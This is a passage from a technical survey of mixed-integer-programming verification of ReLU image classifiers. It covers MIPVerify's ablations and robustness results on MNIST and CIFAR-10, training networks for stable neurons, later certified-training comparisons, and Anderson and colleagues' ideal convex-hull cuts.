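Tjeng and colleagues removed these steps one at a time to measure how much each one helped. They tested on an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs in two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 units. Kolter and Wong had trained it to be robust at ε = 0.1 by minimising an upper bound on its worst-case loss over the perturbation set, which is called certified training. Tjeng and colleagues verified it at the same radius with Gurobi 7.5.2 on a virtual machine with eight 2.2 GHz processors and 8 GB of memory. They limited each solve to 1,200 seconds, and used the same machine and limit for all the robustness results below.

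| Version | Mean time for bounds | Mean time for main solve | Total | Mean search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds over all possible images | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One constant M per neuron | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

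The full system spends 98% of its time computing bounds. The solver then resolves more than 95% of the images without branching. Progressive tightening halves the total time and leaves the number of search nodes unchanged, as expected, since it only skips useless computations.

The main solve took about 700 times as long when the bounds had to hold for all possible images. The third row also leaves out 3,593 seconds of preparation, because the resulting bounds are reusable. The preparation adds about 0.4 seconds per image when spread over the 10,000 images of the MNIST test set, but it would take up most of the time needed to verify just a few.

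Using one constant M in both directions, as most earlier integer-programming verifiers had done, slowed verification far more than any other change. Surprisingly, most of the extra time went into computing the bounds. This is probably because the linear programs for later layers contain the relaxed ReLUs of earlier ones. A loose constant would weaken the bounds at every layer, so more neurons would appear unstable and need their own linear programs.

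The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes MIPVerify as a direct extension of NSVerify that improves on it by precomputing bounds. NSVerify is the verifier based on Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding.

Tjeng and colleagues use the third row to estimate their advantage over Fischetti and Jo, who had separate constants but computed them over all images. They expect MIPVerify to be at least ten times faster. This is an inference, because Fischetti and Jo's code was not public and nobody ran the two systems side by side. The third row also differs slightly from Fischetti and Jo's method, since they bounded neurons with integer programs, which would have given tighter constants but required more computation at the start. The advantage applies only when the perturbation set is limited, which it was not in Fischetti and Jo's main experiment.

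### Adversarial error on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main experiments measured adversarial error on networks that other researchers had trained for robustness, and on some that Tjeng and colleagues trained themselves. Besides MNIST, they used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each adversarial example found raises the lower bound on the adversarial error, and each proof of robustness lowers the upper bound. "Adversarial training" in the table means training on examples generated by PGD.

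| Network and training | ReLUs | ε | Test error | Error found by PGD | MIPVerify's bounds | Earlier upper bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% (exact) | 5.82% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% | 46 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none | 136 s |
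| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% (exact) | 15.41% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, certified | 500 | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 6,244 | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 15 s |

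The first row best shows what a complete verifier adds. Before MIPVerify, this network's adversarial error was known only to lie between PGD's 4.11% and the proven limit of 5.82%, which left 171 of the 10,000 test images undecided. MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 27 of them and proved the other 144 robust. The final error is 4.38%, or 438 images, 189 of which the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours, roughly as long as training the network on one GPU, and the work is easy to split across machines because each image is a separate problem.

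MIPVerify improved both the lower and upper bounds for every network that had earlier ones. For the certified networks, the earlier upper bounds came from the methods used to train them, so one might have expected those bounds to be hard to improve.

"Exact" here refers to the mathematical model of the network, and Gurobi solves that model only up to small numerical tolerances. The deployed network may also round differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that MIPVerify computed a robust accuracy of 97% for networks with planted backdoors that MIPVerify's computing environment did not trigger.

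The residual network shows that the method can handle a very large number of ReLUs, but it is a poor classifier. It mislabels 72.93% of the unaltered test images. These count as errors without any search, so MIPVerify had to examine only the other 2,707 images. It found adversarial examples for 436 of them, proved 2,240 robust and ran out of time on 31. The timeouts make up 0.31% of the test set, or 1.1% of the correctly classified images. The verified accuracy is 22.40%.

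The 500-ReLU network is one of the smallest in the table, yet its adversarial error is only known to lie between 14.36% and 30.81%, because the solver timed out on 16.45% of the images. A complete verifier with a time limit can fail to prove robustness where an incomplete one succeeds. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who had trained the network, used an incomplete verifier that proved 372 of the timed-out images robust, so combining the two verifiers would reduce the upper bound to about 27.1%.

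*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) found that ERAN, an integer-programming verifier, could verify the established MNIST benchmarks and the smallest CIFAR-10 one completely or almost completely in under 50 seconds per image. On the harder networks, the integer-programming encoding did not scale, and a specialised branch-and-bound method verified more images.

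### Why unstable neurons matter more than size

The two small convolutional MNIST networks in the table have the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long to verify. It took longer because the bounds showed fewer of its ReLUs to be always active or always inactive across the allowed perturbations.

| Network | Total ReLUs | Mean unstable | Mean labels eliminated | Mean time |
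|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 200 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, one layer of 500 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 6,244 | 371 | 7.1 | 22 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

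The certified small network had an average of only 121 unstable neurons, each of which needed a binary variable for the solver to branch on, compared with 546 in the adversarially trained network of the same architecture. About 60% of the neurons in the 500-ReLU network were unstable, compared with fewer than 2% in the residual network.

Still, the number of unstable neurons is an imperfect predictor of verification time. The residual network had more than six times as many as the 500-ReLU network but took a twentieth of the time. Tjeng and colleagues partly explain this by noting that verification also gets faster as the bounds eliminate more labels. The bounds eliminated about seven labels per image for the residual network and none for the 500-ReLU network.

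For the residual network, the solver needed no branching on at least half of the images, because the relaxation was tight enough by itself. For the 500-ReLU network, the median was 39 search nodes, and a tenth of the images needed more than 17,600. So a large number of unstable neurons makes a long search possible, but whether it happens depends on how tight the relaxation is and how close the wrong classes' scores come to the correct class's score.

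Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for the certified small network, which Kolter and Wong had trained to be robust at ε = 0.1, and found that the number of unstable neurons rose sharply just beyond 0.102. The increase was more gradual in the 400-ReLU and 500-ReLU networks. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that robust training makes neurons stable, because a network's output is harder to keep constant when small perturbations switch its neurons on and off. They therefore proposed training networks directly for stability, which Xiao and others then did.

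They also tried making the 500-ReLU network easier to verify after training. Many of its weights were close to zero, so they set the smallest ones to exactly zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. Removing 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the output layer's raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. But the bounds on the adversarial error narrowed to 15.03–18.26%, the share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and the mean time dropped from 312 to 70 seconds.

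When they removed 90% of the first layer's weights, the timeouts fell below 1%, but the test error rose to 4.93% and the adversarial error was at least 17.97%. These figures apply only to the altered networks, so they don't settle how robust the original is. But for someone who needs a guarantee, the 80% version is better than the original, because the proven upper bound on its adversarial error is 18.26% instead of 30.81%.

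### The adversarial examples that PGD missed

MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for others on which PGD failed. Tjeng and colleagues verified the small convolutional architecture at four radii, using a separate network with certified training for each. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but an adversarial example exists within ε. All four results were exact, so one can calculate the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed.

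| ε | Test error | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD overestimated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points. Exact verification at that radius took a mean of only 5 seconds per image.

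PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate dropped steeply as the minimum adversarial distortion approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest this is because PGD succeeds only if the gradient leads from its random starting point to an adversarial example. If the nearest example is barely within ε of the image, the adversarial region is probably small, and few starting points lead to it. However, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger radii when the minimum distortion was the same, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

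These success rates are for PGD with a single random starting point. More restarts would have found some of the adversarial examples that PGD missed, but the experiment does not show how many.

Tjeng and colleagues conclude from the pattern that someone could train a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside ε. Such a network would appear robust under PGD but be vulnerable at the advertised radius.

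### How much faster than Reluplex?

The claim that MIPVerify is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex comes from a different experiment, on two ordinarily trained MNIST networks with only 40 and 60 hidden units. The task was to find the minimum l-infinity adversarial distortion for a given wrong class, with results averaged over 100 test images.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake took their Reluplex times from Weng and colleagues' *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) instead of running Reluplex themselves. On the 40-unit network, Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on average, depending on how Weng and colleagues chose the wrong class. On the 60-unit network, it took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours. Weng and colleagues could not verify any larger network with Reluplex in a reasonable time.

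The hardware also differed, since Weng and colleagues used a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Xeon processor, while MIPVerify had eight processors at 2.2 GHz. This could explain at most about a tenfold difference in speed, so MIPVerify was still much faster on these networks. But Tjeng and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so their results do not show which verifier is faster on the collision-avoidance networks for which Katz and colleagues built Reluplex.

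On the same two networks, incomplete methods proved much less robustness than the networks actually had. For a randomly chosen wrong class on the 40-unit network, Reluplex found an average minimum distortion of 0.078. The best incomplete method, which solves linear programs at every layer, could prove robustness only up to 0.032. On the 60-unit network the figures were 0.068 and 0.025. A strong attack found adversarial examples quite close to the true minimum, at an average distance of 0.081 on both networks.

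Weng and colleagues' incomplete method, Fast-Lin, computes bounds with a few matrix products instead of a solver. It proved almost as large a radius as the linear programs did, took 3 to 7 milliseconds per image, and also worked on networks with over 10,000 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues note that progressive tightening could use such methods as a step between interval arithmetic and linear programming.

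### Gurobi, Cbc and GLPK

All these results depend on Gurobi, a commercial solver. To see how much the choice of solver matters, Tjeng and colleagues verified the certified small convolutional network again at ε = 0.1 with two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK.

| Solver | Lower bound on adversarial error | Upper bound | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| Cbc | 4.30% | 4.82% | 18.9 s |
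| GLPK | 3.50% | 7.30% | 35.8 s |

With Cbc, MIPVerify no longer settled every image, but both of its bounds were still better than the 4.11% from PGD and the 5.82% from the earlier proof. With GLPK, both bounds were worse, and the solver timed out on almost 4% of the images. The encoding and time limit were the same for all three solvers, so the choice of solver determined whether MIPVerify gave an exact answer for this network or less information than PGD and an incomplete verifier gave together.

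Researchers are still experimenting with open-source solvers for this purpose. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), Marabou, a verifier that succeeded Reluplex, generates the integer programs, and the open-source solver SYMPHONY solves them. Gurobi still writes the files that SYMPHONY reads.

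## Xiao and colleagues: training networks that are quicker to verify

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues followed up the suggestion of training networks directly for stable neurons, using MIPVerify as the verifier. They started from adversarial training with PGD and added a loss term for stability and several ways of making the network sparser. Jia and Rinard later adapted the training of binarized networks for a similar purpose.

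### The stability loss

A neuron is stable if the lower bound l and the upper bound u on its sum have the same sign. The product sign(l) · sign(u) would detect this, but it is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth substitute, which they call the RS loss:

F(l, u) = −tanh(1 + u · l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so F is close to 1 for a clearly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. Training minimises the usual loss plus a small multiple of F for every neuron. A few pairs of bounds show how F behaves:

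| l | u | 1 + u · l | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −2 | 0.96 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.60 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −0.76 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.99 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.76 |

The derivative with respect to each bound is proportional to the other bound, so for the neuron in the first row, the gradient pushes l up three times as strongly as it pushes u down. The neuron therefore tends to become always active, which requires the smaller change. If the bounds were −3 and 1, it would tend to become always inactive.

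The last row shows that a neuron can reach almost the same loss as one with l = 0 by narrowing its range around zero, while remaining unstable. The loss also has almost no gradient for a neuron with a very wide range, such as −5 to 5, so it does little to stabilise that neuron.

The bounds have to be quick to compute and differentiable, since training recomputes them at every step. Xiao and colleagues use interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons. The loss therefore penalises every unstable neuron, but also some stable ones.

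To reduce this effect, they developed a tighter version that uses neurons known to be always active. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1 and two neurons compute x + 2 and 2 − x. Both are always active, so their outputs add up to 4, whereas ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5. In the last hidden layer of one MNIST network, the ordinary method counted 121% more unstable neurons than MIPVerify did, and the tighter one 37% more. The tighter method needs more memory, so Xiao and colleagues used the ordinary one for their large networks.

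*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also uses a differentiable penalty based on interval bounds to train networks that stand in for another model inside an optimisation problem.

### Sparse weights and pruned neurons

A weight of zero removes a term from the solver's constraints, which makes every linear program smaller. Tjeng and colleagues add that removing tiny weights helps because a wide range of coefficients can cause numerical problems in the solver. When they zeroed 90% of the first-layer weights in their 500-ReLU network, the mean verification time fell from 312 to 22 seconds and test accuracy fell by 0.75 points. The proven upper bound on adversarial error was 18.76%, slightly worse than after zeroing 80%, and they think the heavier pruning probably made the network less robust.

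That experiment removed weights after training. Xiao and colleagues instead encourage sparsity during training with l1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and then set any weight smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero.

They also prune ReLUs. If a neuron is active on fewer than 10% of the training images, they replace its output with 0. If it is inactive on fewer than 10%, they replace the ReLU with the identity function. Either way, the neuron becomes linear for every input and needs no binary variable. This changes the network slightly, so any proof applies to the pruned version.

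Xiao and colleagues added the measures one at a time to the small convolutional MNIST network, which has 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1 to see what each contributed. They ran MIPVerify with Gurobi 7.5.2 on eight 2.2 GHz Xeon cores and allowed 120 seconds per image. Adversarial training alone produced a network so slow to verify that they tested only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each.

| Training | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out | Mean unstable neurons | Mean time for bounds | Mean solve time |
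|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 77% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + l1 regularisation | 99.00% | 82.17% | 13.8% | 505 | 79 s | 22.0 s |
| + zeroing small weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 5.8% | 503 | 19 s | 11.7 s |
| + pruning ReLUs | 98.94% | 91.58% | 2.9% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.5 s |

Most of the improvement came from l1 regularisation, a standard technique that also removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons. Zeroing the small weights left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but halved the solve time, so sparsity helps even when it doesn't make neurons stable.

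Plate and colleagues also found that regularising a ReLU network makes optimisation problems that contain it faster to solve. In their experiments, strong regularisation reduced accuracy, while moderate l1 regularisation sometimes improved it.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues then trained the small architecture for five settings, with and without the stability loss. Both versions use l1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning. Each cell below gives the figure without the loss first, then the figure with it.

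| Setting | Mean unstable neurons | Mean solve time | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 278 → 101 | 6.4 → 0.5 s | 98.94 → 98.68% | 91.58 → 94.33% | 2.9 → 0.05% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% | 4.3 → 0.2% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% | 5.8 → 1.0% |
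| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% | 4.7 → 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% | 26.4 → 2.5% |

Solve times fell by a factor of 4 to 13 on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 on CIFAR-10. These factors exclude the time spent computing bounds, which the loss reduced by less. When both are counted, verification at ε = 0.1 on MNIST went from about 16 seconds per image to 5.5, a threefold speedup rather than a thirteenfold one. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the total time fell by only a quarter.

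They also trained the large convolutional architecture with the stability loss. Computing its bounds took so long that they verified only the first 1,000 test images, which leaves a sampling error of roughly one to three percentage points in the verified accuracy.

| Setting | Mean unstable neurons | Mean time for bounds | Mean solve time | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
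| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 120 | 157 s | 0.3 s | 98.95% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 133 | 171 s | 2.9 s | 98.21% | 89.1% | 1.3% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 251 | 166 s | 37.5 s | 97.54% | 59.6% | 24.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 197 | 336 s | 29.9 s | 61.41% | 41.4% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 247 | 402 s | 20.1 s | 42.81% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The large network had a higher verified accuracy than the small one only at ε = 0.1 on MNIST. Xiao and colleagues report no verification results for large networks trained without the loss. They report that at ε = 0.1, interval arithmetic labelled 836 neurons unstable after training without the loss and 150 after training with it, while test accuracy fell only from 99.04% to 98.95%.

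### Does the network just fit the verifier?

Rounding errors aside, no training method can make a complete verifier accept a false claim. That is one reply to the objection that this training makes the network suit the verifier at the expense of the accuracy and robustness people want from it.

Dependence on one verifier is a bigger problem for incomplete methods. Xiao and colleagues point out that when Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang applied their incomplete verifier to a network trained for Kolter and Wong's, it proved less than 10% robust accuracy, and the reverse combination did equally badly. Stable neurons should help any verifier that branches on ReLUs or relaxes them, although Xiao and colleagues tested only MIPVerify.

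Training with the loss lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. On MNIST, the drop was less than half a percentage point in each setting. At ε = 0.1, making the loss's weight about four times as high made solving 65 times faster than without the loss, but lowered accuracy by a full point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, test accuracy fell by ten points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

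Whether the loss also reduces true robustness is harder to determine, because many images timed out for the networks trained without it. For each network, the share of images on which it is really robust lies between the verified accuracy and the share for which neither PGD nor MIPVerify found an adversarial example:

| Setting | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.58–94.45% | 94.33–94.38% |
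| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 86.45–90.71% | 89.79–89.98% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.99–83.83% | 80.68–81.70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.53–50.23% | 45.93–47.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 7.09–31.28% | 20.27–22.74% |

In all five settings, the range for true robustness with the loss lies inside the range without it, so these results don't show whether the loss made the networks more or less robust. At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, it lowered true robustness by at most 0.12 percentage points. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the loss nearly tripled verified accuracy, but true robustness could be as high as 31.28% without it and is at most 22.74% with it. PGD accuracy also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, which suggests that the loss did reduce robustness here. Someone who needs proofs would still prefer the network trained with the loss, at least until a faster verifier can determine how robust the other one is.

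Xiao and colleagues got a better compromise from a milder version of the training, which used ordinary interval arithmetic in the loss. At 8/255, the network kept 278 unstable neurons and had a test accuracy of 46.19%, almost six points higher than with the tighter bounds. Its verified accuracy was 18.90%, only 1.4 points lower.

The same trade-off appears in later work on stability. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) combines its own training method with the stability loss. On one large Fashion-MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the combination raised the share of verified inputs from zero to 30%, but according to the paper it may also reduce accuracy and robustness.

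### What certified training reaches now

Even in 2018, some certified training methods did better on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues list a verified accuracy of 53.89% at 2/255 for a network by Wong and colleagues, compared with 45.93% for their own. They also mention work by Gowal and colleagues from the same year, which uses interval arithmetic to compute the worst loss. It propagates the intervals to the output scores, finds the highest loss they allow, and trains the network to reduce that loss instead of penalising unstable neurons.

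Most of the leading methods for ReLU networks now combine this upper bound on the worst-case loss with a lower bound from an attack. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_interval, where α sets the weight of each bound. Two papers add a teacher network that has had only adversarial training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to match the output of the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train it to match the teacher's output probabilities.

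The table gives verified accuracy, with test accuracy in brackets. All the figures except those of Xiao and colleagues come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Setting | Xiao and colleagues, small network | Interval training alone | De Palma | Melis and colleagues | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 94.33% (98.68%) | 98.26% (98.87%) | – | 98.53% (99.25%) | 98.14% (99.01%) |
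| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 80.68% (97.33%) | 93.80% (98.54%) | – | 93.98% (98.85%) | 93.40% (98.46%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 45.93% (61.12%) | 55.99% (67.49%) | 64.60% (81.55%) | 65.08% (79.21%) | 56.94% (67.72%) |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 20.27% (40.45%) | 35.28% (48.51%) | 35.52% (55.13%) | 35.84% (53.69%) | 40.39% (54.84%) |

Besides the training, the networks and verifiers have changed since 2018. The newer ReLU networks have seven layers, and both 2026 papers use specialised branch-and-bound verifiers instead of a general integer-programming solver.

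Well-tuned interval training alone comes within 0.3 points of the best MNIST results and within 0.6 points of the best ReLU result at 8/255. The newer methods raise verified accuracy substantially only at 2/255. At 8/255 the leading ReLU methods are too close to rank with confidence. De Palma's six repetitions averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of half a point either way, and Melis and colleagues' method scored 35.84% in one experiment and 35.60% in another.

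Making networks easier to verify still lowers their accuracy, and one can estimate by how much by comparing each network with its teacher. In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, the trained networks' test accuracy was less than 0.6 points below their teachers' on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it was 9.5 points lower at 2/255 and almost 20 points lower at 8/255. The share of CIFAR-10 images on which the trained networks withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was also 4 to 5 points lower than for their teachers. But the teachers' robustness is almost impossible to prove. The verifier could not prove any teacher robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

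SortNet, which leads at a radius of 8/255, is designed so that its outputs never change by more than its input does. A large enough margin between the scores therefore proves robustness without any search. SortNet is not a ReLU network, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius.

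## Anderson and colleagues: tighter integer-programming formulations

Bound tightening improves the relaxation by narrowing the range of each neuron's sum. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) improves the relaxation without changing these bounds. It adds to the big-M constraints a family of inequalities that is as tight as possible for a single neuron. On one small MNIST architecture, this made Gurobi about 7 times as fast when the network was trained normally and 47 times as fast when it was trained with l1 regularisation.

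### Where the big-M encoding is loose

If a neuron's sum a could be any number between its bounds, the big-M constraints would be as tight as possible. Their relaxation is Ehlers's triangle, the convex hull of the ReLU's graph (the smallest convex set that contains it). Every linear relaxation must contain this hull, because a linear constraint that holds at two points also holds everywhere between them.

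But a is a weighted sum of several inputs, each with its own range, and the triangle depends only on a, not on the individual inputs. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At the point (1, 0), a is −0.5 and the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any output up to the triangle's upper edge, which is 0.5 × (−0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25.

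Every convex relaxation must allow an output of 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5), because that point is halfway between (0, 0), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 0.5. The point (1, 0) has the same sum, but it is a corner of the square and doesn't lie between any other two points in it, so the hull allows only the true output there. The big-M constraints depend only on the sum, so they allow the same outputs at both points.

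The error of the big-M relaxation can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. If half of them are 1 and the other half are −1, the true output is 0, which is the only value the hull allows, but the big-M relaxation also allows 50.

### One inequality for every subset of inputs

Let y be the neuron's output, b its bias, and z a binary variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive (the reverse of Fischetti and Jo's convention). Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the smallest and largest values that the term wᵢxᵢ can take. For every subset I of the inputs, Anderson and colleagues require

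y ≤ Σ (wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ(1 − z)) + Σ qᵢz + bz

where the first sum runs over the inputs in I and the second over the rest. If the neuron is active, z is 1 and the right-hand side is the neuron's sum with some terms replaced by their largest values, so it is at least y. If the neuron is inactive, only the differences wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ remain. These are never negative, and y is 0.

Together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and the ranges of the inputs, these inequalities describe the hull exactly. In the example there are four:

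- I empty: y ≤ 0.5z
- I = {1}: y ≤ x₁ − 0.5z
- I = {2}: y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z
- I = {1, 2}: y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z

The first and last inequalities are the two big-M upper constraints. At (1, 0) with z = 0.5, both allow y = 0.25. The inequality for I = {2} removes this point because it requires y ≤ −0.25. Choosing another z doesn't allow a positive y at (1, 0), because this inequality and y ≥ 0 force z to be 0, and the first inequality then gives y = 0. Adding the first and third inequalities gives y ≤ 0.5x₂, a cut that doesn't involve z.

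Anderson and colleagues call this formulation ideal because every corner of the relaxed feasible set has z equal to 0 or 1. A solver would never have to branch on a problem with only one such neuron. The property doesn't hold for a whole network, so the solver still has to branch there.

A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ inequalities, one for each subset of its inputs, and none is redundant. A neuron whose input is a 4 × 4 patch of pixels has 65,536 inequalities, and one whose input is a whole MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴.

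### Finding the inequality to add

The solver needs only the few inequalities that its current relaxed solution violates. Each input contributes wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ(1 − z) to the right-hand side if it belongs to I, and qᵢz if it doesn't. Choosing the smaller contribution for each input gives the tightest inequality at a given point. This takes one comparison per input, so the time is linear in n even though the number of inequalities is exponential.

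In the example, with z = 0.5, the first input would contribute 1 inside I and 0.5 outside, so it stays out. The second would contribute 0 inside and 0.5 outside, so it goes in. This gives I = {2}, whose inequality removes the point.

The solver starts with the big-M model and solves its relaxation. It then checks each neuron in this way, adds the violated inequalities and solves again. Each added inequality is a cutting plane, or cut, which removes relaxed solutions but no whole-number ones.

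The earlier extended formulation also describes the hull. It needs few constraints, but it gives each neuron its own copy of all its inputs, so the number of variables grows with the number of connections in the network rather than the number of neurons.

Anderson and colleagues also treat max-pooling and other maxima of several linear functions. Tjeng and colleagues get their constants for these maxima by bounding each function separately. Anderson and colleagues instead bound the difference between each pair of functions, which can give much smaller constants when the functions rise and fall together.

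### Results on MNIST

The test network had 692 ReLUs, 676 in a convolutional layer and 16 in a later dense layer. Anderson and colleagues trained one version normally and one with l1 regularisation, as Xiao and colleagues had suggested, and reached test accuracies of 97.2% and 98.0%. For each version, they chose 100 test images and paired each image with a random wrong class. They then ran Gurobi 7.5.2 to search for the largest margin by which that class could outscore the right one at ε = 0.1, using one thread of a 2.3 GHz machine and at most 30 minutes.

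The times and gaps below are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very slow runs. The runs in the first and third rows had Gurobi's own cuts switched off.

| Formulation | Time, ordinary training | Gap | Fastest on | Time, l1 regularisation | Gap | Fastest on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M with hull cuts | 174 s | 0.53% | 81 | 9.2 s | 0% | 100 |
| Big-M with Gurobi's cuts | 1,233 s | 6.03% | 0 | 435 s | 1.80% | 0 |
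| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s | 125.6% | 0 | 1,646 s | 21.5% | 0 |
| Extended | 890 s | 1.26% | 6 | 1,120 s | 3.00% | 0 |

On the normally trained network, big-M with Gurobi's cuts ran out of time on 79 of the 100 problems. On the regularised network, it solved 70, while big-M with hull cuts solved all 100 in under two minutes each, 69 of them in under 10 seconds. Regularisation raised the share of stable ReLUs from 27.8% to 73.1%, which helps explain why both big-M versions became faster.

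Finding the largest margin is harder than answering the yes-or-no question, so the speedup for verification could differ. The baselines were other encodings, not MIPVerify or another complete verifier.

### When the cuts do not pay for themselves

The extended formulation is as tight for each neuron as the hull cuts, but it was slower than plain big-M on the regularised network. A tighter relaxation reduces branching but also makes the linear programs larger, and the extra time spent solving them can exceed the time saved.

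Cuts also can't help much if there is little search to shorten. On the small MNIST network with certified training, MIPVerify spent only 2% of its time on the main solve, so using the cuts there would have saved at most 2% of the total time.

Finally, the hull reflects each input's range but not the dependencies between inputs. In the earlier example with h₁ = max(0, p) and h₂ = max(0, −p), the hull of a neuron that adds the two still includes the corner where both equal 1, which no value of p can produce. Bound tightening does use such dependencies, so it makes sense to combine the two methods.

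### The convex relaxation barrier

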